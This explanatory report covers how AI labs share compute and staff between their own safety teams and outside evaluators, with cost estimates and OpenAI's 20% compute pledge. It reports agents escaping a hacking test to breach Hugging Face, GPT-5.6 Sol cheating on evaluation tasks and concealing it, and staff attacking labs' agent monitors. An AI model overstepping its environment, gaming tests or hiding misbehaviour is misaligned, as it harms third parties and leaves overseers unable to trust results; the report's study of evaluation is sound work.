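# How AI labs divide compute and safety-testing capacity between their own teams and outside evaluators

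## The resources being divided and the teams that need them

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them, and sometimes before their own staff use them. They do most of this testing themselves and leave some of it to outsiders, including research nonprofits, security firms, government institutes and academics. Testing takes computing power, skilled people and time with the model. A lab also needs these to train its next model and serve its customers, so every test leaves less for that other work.

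Few people outside the field were interested in the arrangements between labs and outside testers until July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an in-house test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

### Compute, people and time

Compute is processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips, that labs use to train, run and test models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts software and data centres as compute. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the trained model to get output. Most safety testing is inference, the same activity as serving customers, and uses the same kind of machine. Labs meter and price inference in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a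 model reads and writes.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give the model a few hundred security puzzles and count how many it solves. Red teaming is less structured, with people attacking the model or its safeguards to find faults so that the lab can fix them.

A low score on an evaluation may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. It can involve writing better instructions, adding software tools, allowing many attempts, or testing a "helpful-only" version, which the lab has trained to comply with requests instead of refusing them. Elicitation also uses compute, since a model can solve harder problems when it has more computing power to answer with. A tester on a small budget may therefore conclude that a model is harmless when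 a well-funded attacker could make it do dangerous things.

Outside testing needs biologists and security researchers who can design a meaningful test, and engineers who can keep a model running for the testers and answer their questions. All of these people are in short supply. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) names staff capacity and security as the two main obstacles to wider outside testing. Opening a model to outsiders safely can involve temporary accounts, secure document transfer and records of who did what, and a lab may have nobody with both the experience and the time to set these up. The paper suggests common standards, so that labs and testers spend less time negotiating, and a dedicated liaison at the lab. Both seem sensible, though the lab would also have to find staff for the liaison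 role.

Time here means the testing window, or how long an evaluator has with a model before the lab decides to release or use it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With more days, testers can design tests for the particular model, find the bugs in them and run them again. But longer testing also takes up more of the lab's supervising staff's time and can interfere with a launch. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) think that shortage of time and resources may be the most significant barrier to rigorous outside assessment. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, which gives them first-hand knowledge of the work but also an interest in the conclusion. They rely on their own experience where published sources run out.

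Money relieves only some of these shortages. It can buy more chips, which let a tester run a thousand attempts in parallel, but extra chips do little to help the analyst who has to read the results and notice that the model failed because a connection timed out.

### The teams inside a lab

Labs organise their safety staff differently and the jobs overlap, but the kinds of work are similar across labs. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models behave as people intend. Their experiments often involve training models as well as running them, so they can need far more compute than testers do. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to a team of this sort.

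Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model could give real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, for example, and they want the model at full strength with its protections off. Safeguards teams build those protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitoring systems that flag bad behaviour in use. Unlike a test, monitoring uses compute for as long as the model is running. In-house red teams try to get past all these protections.

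At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee weigh what these teams find. In a statement on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it would take its review to both under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

In-house teams have great advantages because they can examine any stage of training and talk directly to the colleague who ran it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the lab's computing budget, staff and specialised tools, but argue for using them because labs have conflicting incentives and blind spots. A lab judges whether its own product is safe to release while also pursuing capability, speed and market position, and its managers can press a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. Even without pressure, close-knit teams tend to talk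 themselves out of their doubts. In-house tests may still be right, but a reader outside the company has little way of telling.

### The teams outside

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues counted only a handful of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues also list as a nonprofit, studies whether models might covertly work against the people who built them. SecureBio focuses on biological risks. Irregular, a commercial security firm, has tested OpenAI's models for hacking ability. Other specialists, including Gray Swan, Haize Labs and FAR.AI, try to break models' safeguards.

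The UK and US governments have their own testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Both have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and found problems that the companies then fixed. This is fairly good evidence that outside testing can catch problems that developers miss, because the companies had already had a chance to test the models themselves.

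Academics mostly use the same public service as any customer. Their work is the easiest to expand because it requires no special permission, but relying on public access also limits what they can examine.

Rival labs can test each other too. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run their in-house safety evaluations on the other's models that summer. The topics included jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards), hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and scheming (pursuing hidden aims). The exercise covered only models that were already public. A rival has the staff and compute that a nonprofit lacks, but it also has a commercial interest in the result.

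As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind used outside evaluators but usually did not name them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese model before its release. Evaluators also lacked the capacity to give every leading lab the most thorough kind of audit at once. They already choose between jobs, based partly on how risky the model looks and partly on how much they expect to learn.

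### Why outsiders depend on the company they test

OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are closed-weight, which means the developer keeps the weights to itself and runs the model only on machines it owns or rents. Outsiders send text to the model over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, and receive text back. Without the weights, they cannot run the model or examine its internals on their own hardware, no matter how many chips they have.

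The party under test therefore supplies the means of testing. The lab decides which version the tester sees, when access starts and stops, and how many requests the tester may send in a given time (the rate limit). It also decides how deep the tester can look:

- Black-box access covers only what goes in and what comes out.
- Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
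- White-box access opens up all the internal values, including the weights, and lets the tester work with them.

Most outside evaluators have had black-box access only.

Brundage and colleagues list everyday consequences such as "crushingly low rate limits", interface faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates during an evaluation that make earlier results worthless. Providers under heavy load have also swapped in a weaker or compressed version of a model without notice. A tester with black-box access may be unable to check whether the model has changed since the previous day.

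Waiting until release and testing as an ordinary customer does not solve the problem. The public product's protections can hide what the underlying model can do, and Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits may keep a tester from collecting enough results for a reliable statistic. The lab has also already made the decision that the test might have informed.

Outside evaluators depend on the lab even when it gives them generous access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, in which OpenAI undertakes to provide models, checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) and "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". Apollo can reach its own conclusions, but it cannot get these resources anywhere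 else. An evaluator that hopes to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can create implicit pressure.

Labs have real reasons for keeping control. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal, and an evaluator who works for several labs could carry one company's secrets to another. The word probabilities that come with grey-box access can also reveal something about a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues argue that labs can manage most of these risks with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and "structured access", in which outsiders run deeper analyses through an interface without holding the weights. These measures largely answer the security objection, but outside evaluators still depend on the labs because the analysis runs on the labs' machines.

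The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it without a rate limit, examine its internal values and retrain it to see what abilities emerge. Access doesn't expire, and no provider can change the version being tested. But testers have to find the hardware, which is expensive for the largest models, and they can only start working this way after publication, when the developer can no longer recall the copies. Before then, they need the developer's cooperation, just as they would with a closed model. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, for example, it asked outside reviewers to criticise its risk assessment and showed them unpublished drafts.

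### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online library where much of the field stores and shares open-weight models and data. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked and breached the company's internal systems. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment it believed was isolated, and according to OpenAI, they went to Hugging Face to get the answers. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and left off the usual classifiers to measure the most the models could do. This is ordinary practice in such tests, and the failure was that the environment did not contain the agents.

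tportal's *Šef hakiranog startupa poručio OpenAI-ju* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it, and that OpenAI came forward on 21 July. OpenAI said that its own security team had found the anomalous activity. The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’*, relying on Reuters, reported that OpenAI noticed the activity only well after the threat was over and Hugging Face had alerted the FBI. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's team found the activity late.

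OpenAI said in its statement that it tightened its controls afterwards "at the cost of research velocity", an admission that safety work and research compete for the same time. It also said that it had never meant to release the prototype, so a right for outsiders to test models before release would not have covered that model.

On 25 July Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the records of the agents' actions so that any researcher could study them, and to commit $100 million of compute to building defences. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. METR had by then documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour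 across the major companies.

Dozens of public interest groups and academics then urged Congress to investigate, objecting that private companies could run tests with real-world consequences without enforceable standards. A Republican Congress was unlikely to act on a letter from mostly liberal organisations, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. But some Republicans were also concerned. Representative Jay Obernolte of California cited the incident as a reason to give CAISI more resources, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry on 10 September, as Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement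 with four firms*.

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack and the days leading up to it, but ends before the eight days in which OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible and told the public.

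## What a safety evaluation costs in compute, staff and time

OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026 required staff time as well as a model and chips. People had to write the tasks, build the environment, set up the agents and afterwards work out from the records what the agents had done. Most evaluations of agents involve similar steps, and the step that uses the most compute can be the quickest.

METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each estimate requires about 1,000 runs. These should finish in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks.

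### From writing the tasks to writing the report

A tester first has to write instructions for each task, decide what counts as success and check that the scoring works. METR also pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks so that it knows how long a person needs. This preparation takes a lot of expert time and hardly any compute. The tasks also need maintenance afterwards. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily get credit without doing the work.

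Engineers then build the environment the agent will work in. The environment is fairly simple in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. The model works in one software container and a proof checker runs in another. Neither has a network connection, so Epoch gives the model an offline library of 476,000 papers. A hacking test may need a cyber range, a simulated network of computers for the agent to attack.

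Some environments also need powerful chips of their own. In MLE-Bench, agents train models for 75 machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours on one chip for each. One pass through all 75 takes 1,800 chip-hours, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face's site.

Elicitation comes next and mostly takes engineers' time. METR tries the new model on a small, separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step) and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. If the model is unreleased, METR also has to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar API.

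The main runs start after that, and they use most of the tokens. METR makes six attempts at each task. Runs often have to start again because the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. On two of the tests in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents, roughly 40% of runs had errors in the environment.

Grading can take little staff time if a program can check the answer, but someone still has to read enough of the transcripts (the full records of what the model did) to know whether a success was real. Writing the report takes more staff time, sometimes at both the evaluator and the lab. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report that METR (2026) published in June on GPT-5.6 Sol.

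### The cost formula

For a test that runs on metered tokens, the cost is roughly:

**tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + staff + environment**

The price per token is an average, because providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of what agents can build on a fixed budget, counts an output token as two fresh input tokens and a cached input token as a tenth of a fresh one. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed and stored. Agents use a lot of it, because the scaffold usually sends the whole session so far back to the model at every step.

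Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 tasks × 10 attempts × 5 million tokens × $1 per million | $5,000 |
| Staff | 3 people × 2 weeks × $4,000 a week | $24,000 |
| Environment | Servers, software and repairs | $6,000 |
| Total | | $35,000 |

In an evaluation of this size, staff cost almost five times as much as compute. If the testers let each attempt use 50 million tokens, compute rises to $50,000 and the total to $80,000. Doubling the number of attempts as well would add another $50,000, and the same three people would have twice as many transcripts.

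Evaluation prices vary widely. The UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. Single runs are cheap, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. Running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000.

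Spending more does not guarantee a better test. On one set of web-browsing tasks on the leaderboard, one agent cost $1,577 to run and succeeded 40% of the time, while another, with a different model and scaffold, cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time.

Falling token prices have not made testing cheaper overall, because newer tests use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had stayed about the same, though the price for some models had risen to thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the price of an ordinary run at several hundred dollars and says a developer may need dozens of runs.

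FrontierMath Erdős tests mathematical ability rather than danger, but Epoch AI has been unusually open about its cost. Each model gets one attempt at each of the 68 problems, and each attempt must stop after $300 or 72 hours of working time, so the full test can cost at most $20,400 per model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the actual cost for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at roughly $20,000. The model solved two problems and ran out of budget on all the others.

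| Evaluation | What the price covers | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI hacking tasks | One run, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average | AISI |
| SWE-bench Verified | One agent, all tasks once | Several hundred dollars, or thousands for some models | *EarlyEval*, *The Price of Progress* |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | One agent, all tasks once | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
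| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 competitions once | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | One agent, 20 papers, with grading | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| FrontierMath Erdős | One model, 68 problems once | About $20,000 | Epoch AI |

### How many runs are enough

If a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing no dangerous behavior in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, that chance is about 35% for ten runs and 0.5% for 50 runs.

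Rarer behaviour takes far more runs to detect. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester has about a 61% chance of seeing nothing in 50 runs, and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At the same rate, a company that runs the agent a million times a day would see the behaviour about 10,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the test conditions resemble real use. If the behaviour appears only in a situation the tester never set up, *p* is zero in the test and the tester won't find the behaviour, however many runs they do.

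Testers who make too few attempts can also miss a model's ability to do a hard task. AISI gave a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of its two cyber ranges. The model completed one range six times and the other, which no model had completed before, three times. If the true success rate on that range were 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no successes, and might have reported that no model could yet complete it.

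Testing a model only a few times can also make it look more dependable than it is. The Hugging Face article cites a customer-service test in which an agent succeeded in 60% of single runs but got only 25% of tasks right in all eight runs. Which figure matters depends on the risk, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while a company that relies on a model to follow a safety rule needs it to do so every time.

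### What larger token budgets reveal

Testers also have to decide when to stop each run. Until late 2025 the choice rarely made much difference, because models got stuck early and kept failing when given more tokens. The March study by UK AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

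Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. On that pattern, going from 50 to 100 million tokens gains no more than going from 5 to 10 million, but uses ten times as many additional tokens. Measuring the last few points therefore takes a lot of compute, though a well-funded attacker could still pay for it.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models on two cyber ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

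UK AISI estimates that the corporate attack, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped the runs at 10 million tokens could have concluded that the models could not complete the attack.

A low token limit hinders agents most on long tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would need. UK AISI's rough estimates are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In its hacking tests, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The higher limit also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper across the past year's models.

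*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect outside hacking. It ran up to 12 models on seven tests, with five attempts per task and limits between 5 million and 100 million tokens. Results in advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work kept improving well past the usual token limits. Newer models usually gained more than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may miss much more of what this year's model can do.

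In some of these runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was right and could try again. Such feedback suits hacking, where an attacker can often see whether a break-in has worked, but in many fields nobody can check an answer so quickly. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that higher reasoning effort made most runs less accurate.

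A low limit can also make a slow agent look incapable. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the normal time on a set of command-line tasks. Most of the gap between two harnesses (also called scaffolds) disappeared, which suggests one was slower rather than less capable.

One way to choose a token limit is to calculate the cost per success, which is the money spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit increases, then rises again when the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already gone wrong. Irregular proposed the measure to show whether an attack would be affordable. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a tester with little money, but the model may be able to do much more with a higher one.

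When Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets, different set-ups and repeated tries, the model solved five of the 68 problems instead of two. The total cost was over $220,000, which raised the cost per solved problem from about $10,000 to more than $44,000. Each successful attempt cost no more than $1,384, and nearly all the money went on failures. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut those attempts off.

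### Why money alone does not buy capacity

A tester with unlimited tokens still needs tasks that are hard enough. Of the 228 tasks in METR's collection in January 2026, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and had to estimate the rest. By May, METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Running more attempts would not fix that, because a model that already passes nearly every task would keep passing them.

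UK AISI has a similar shortage. Its narrower hacking tasks each test a single skill. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of these tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Long tasks are slow to make because people have to try them. To time a 16-hour task, METR must find a skilled professional and pay for two working days per attempt, and only successful attempts count towards the result. Automation can help with some of the building. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,148 working cyber ranges by setting each of 287 attacks in four kinds of network. The models had at most an hour for each range, and the best model failed on nearly half of them. The method can produce many medium-length tests, but it has not yet been shown to do the same for attacks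 that would take an expert several days.

Long runs also take time, which extra chips may not reduce. GPT-6 Astra worked for 15 and 16 hours on the two problems it solved in Epoch's official run. An attempt that uses all 72 hours takes up almost half of a one-week testing window, no matter how many other attempts run in parallel.

Some evaluation work uses hardly any runs. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October, it reported that two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies. The scarce resource in this work was people who could think of attacks that the company's own engineers had missed. Brundage and colleagues say that increasing the number of qualified auditors without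 lowering standards is one of the field's most urgent problems.

Reviewing transcripts is the other bottleneck. In the invented example above, spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 transcripts would take 500 hours, but three people have only about 240 working hours in two weeks.

An evaluation's result can be useless if no one reads the transcripts of the runs. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the margin of error ran from 13 to 11,400 hours and several of the long tasks had no data left. METR did not consider any of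 these numbers robust, and it could not have identified the cheating by using more compute.

### How far AI graders help

Evaluators don't need an AI grader when a program can check the answer. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, and a simple program can check whether an agent found the secret string hidden in a hacking task. McFadyen and colleagues graded five of their seven tests by program and used another language model for the other two. But a program that checks only the final answer can't detect whether the model reached it legitimately, as the GPT-5.6 Sol runs showed.

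An AI grader can read the full transcripts of thousands of runs, but the price depends on the model. For PaperBench, running an agent cost about $400 per paper. Grading the attempt cost $66 with o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and would have cost about $830 with the larger o1, about twice as much as running the agent.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. This saves a great deal of reading, but a suspicious run that both the software and the staff miss is counted as a genuine success. METR's account includes no error rate for the automated flagging.

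If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs and the grader catches only a share *d* of those cases, the chance of missing the behaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *dp*)ⁿ. For behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it in 50 runs rises from 0.5% with a perfect grader to about 8% with one that catches half of the cases. This assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. A grader that cannot recognise a particular trick will miss it in every run.

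People can check for this by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed. If the grader missed something in one in ten of those transcripts, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one such case. Reading the sample takes a few days instead of several weeks, but it is much less likely to catch rare failures and depends on the readers recognising what they see. Even careful readers can struggle when a model hides the evidence, and METR listed concealing misbehaviour among GPT-5.6 Sol's faults.

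Testers can also save by running less of each evaluation. *EarlyEval* predicts how a run will end and stops it early, while *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looks for smaller sets of tasks that can stand in for the full test. The Hugging Face article reports that testers can cut the cost of simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but that the best published reduction for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5. A correct ranking is enough for choosing a product, but a safety tester often needs to know whether a model can succeed at all, and stopping early could miss the late successes that UK AISI found only after tens of millions of tokens.

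## How labs divide compute among their own teams

An in-house safety team that wants to run an agent for 100 million tokens instead of 10 million has to get the extra compute from its own lab, where it competes with customers, training runs and other researchers for chips. The lab already owns or rents the chips, so the team doesn't need free credits, as an outside tester might.

AI companies have to book much of their computing capacity years in advance, before they know how much their customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A lab's total supply of chips is therefore more or less fixed within any one quarter, and chips that go to a safety team come from somebody else.

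### What else the chips are for

Serving customers brings in the revenue, and a customer's request needs an answer within seconds. Large training runs keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, so a lab plans them far ahead and loses a lot by interrupting one. Researchers use smaller experiments to test new training methods before the company commits to them in a large run. Safety work overlaps with all of these, since alignment experiments look much like other research and monitoring has to run wherever the model runs.

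Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on its own work rather than on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out the split from the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this, or 27%, down from 44% a year earlier, and free access to its chatbot, Claude, took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic also says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had available, so it apparently kept chips for research that could have served paying customers.

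Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes a similar shortage. In a video at the end of 2025, he said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. In 2026 he told a conference that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand, Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports. Brockman has a reason to stress the shortage, because OpenAI needs investors to pay for its data centres, but the company has also acted on it. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarises an interview in which Brockman said that a hard compute budget had forced OpenAI to rank its projects. A personal assistant and an agent for difficult work ranked highest, but OpenAI lacked the compute to support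 both at once. It had moved compute from Sora, its video generator, to another line of models.

Neither of the projects at the top of Brockman's list is a safety project, but he was talking about products, so the list is weak evidence of where safety ranks. Anthropic tells investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company also says the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and it does not disclose how much it has spent on safety research.

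### Who decides

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides it. More is known about OpenAI, at least for 2023 and 2024, because people familiar with one of its safety teams talked to a journalist. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes a compute budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects, called "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the safety team when the company refused its requests. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions, so the people who decided on these requests were also responsible for the company's other research and its technology.

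That reporting line seems to have become more formal in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he would stop directly overseeing safety and security so he could raise capital and build data centres. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Brockman. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* attributes this account to The Information, but it appeared on Intelligibberish, a small website that is not a strong source. If the account is right, one executive now answers for both the research that makes models more capable and the work that might delay them. This could help a safety team because its boss has real influence over who gets chips, or hurt it because he has to weigh its requests against his other goals.

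Personal influence matters in any system where teams have to ask for compute. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a press report reposted by aggregoctt, quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's research plans, who said that for anyone outside the central teams "it becomes increasingly political". That person was talking about exploratory research, but Kahn's sources said much the same about their safety team. They said that after Ilya Sutskever, its senior leader, left, nobody remaining on the team had enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

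### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the team, called Superalignment, in July 2023. Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. Its job was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, which Kahn quotes, OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date", to be used over four years.

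Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike had both resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Senior managers had routinely turned down its flex requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

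Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike made the central complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to remove Altman and Altman came back, but another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

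OpenAI did answer later in 2024, in a letter to a group of US senators. It wrote that it had always meant the commitment for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team", and that it was still honoring that commitment.

OpenAI's 2023 wording gives this reading some support, because the company said it expected many teams to contribute, although it called the new team its chief bet in basic research. But people at the time generally took the compute to be the team's. In *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month, Shapira wrote that OpenAI would dedicate the 20% to its superalignment team. OpenAI also later described the compute's purpose more broadly. In 2023 it was for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems smarter than any person, but in the letter it was for "AI safety", which could include filters on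 today's ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI always intended to share the compute among several teams, that doesn't explain why it kept refusing requests from the one it had called its chief bet.

Altman also restated the pledge in 2024, saying OpenAI would dedicate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In the letter to the senators, OpenAI promised at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" by July 2023, spread over several years. That is much less than a fifth of everything the company runs, which is what Altman's wording suggests.

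In 2026 an investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of the article. This fits what Kahn's sources said. How far the team's share fell short of the promise depends on whether the figure is a percentage of OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or of the larger amount the company had by May 2024.

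### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The choice makes a large difference when a lab is growing fast. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its capacity every year, to 300 units in the second year, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. Over the four years it can use 4,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit of compute running for a year. These numbers and the results in the table are invented.

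| What the lab gives to safety | Unit-years over four years | Share of all compute | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything it has | 800 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units each year (20% of the first year's capacity) | 80 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units each year (the same 20 units, spread over four years) | 20 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

A lab could describe any of these as 20%, though the largest is 40 times the smallest. The 2023 wording fits the two smaller amounts better, because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured "to date", not of what it would buy later. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

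The smallest amount in the table is 5% of the lab's compute in the first year, the only year in which the Superalignment team existed. If the team got 1–2% of OpenAI's total, it got less than that, unless the total had grown at least two and a half times in the meantime. OpenAI's best defence is that it could have planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. On that schedule, it had not broken its promise when it disbanded the team. But nobody had told the team about such a plan, and researchers can't design experiments around chips that may arrive in three years.

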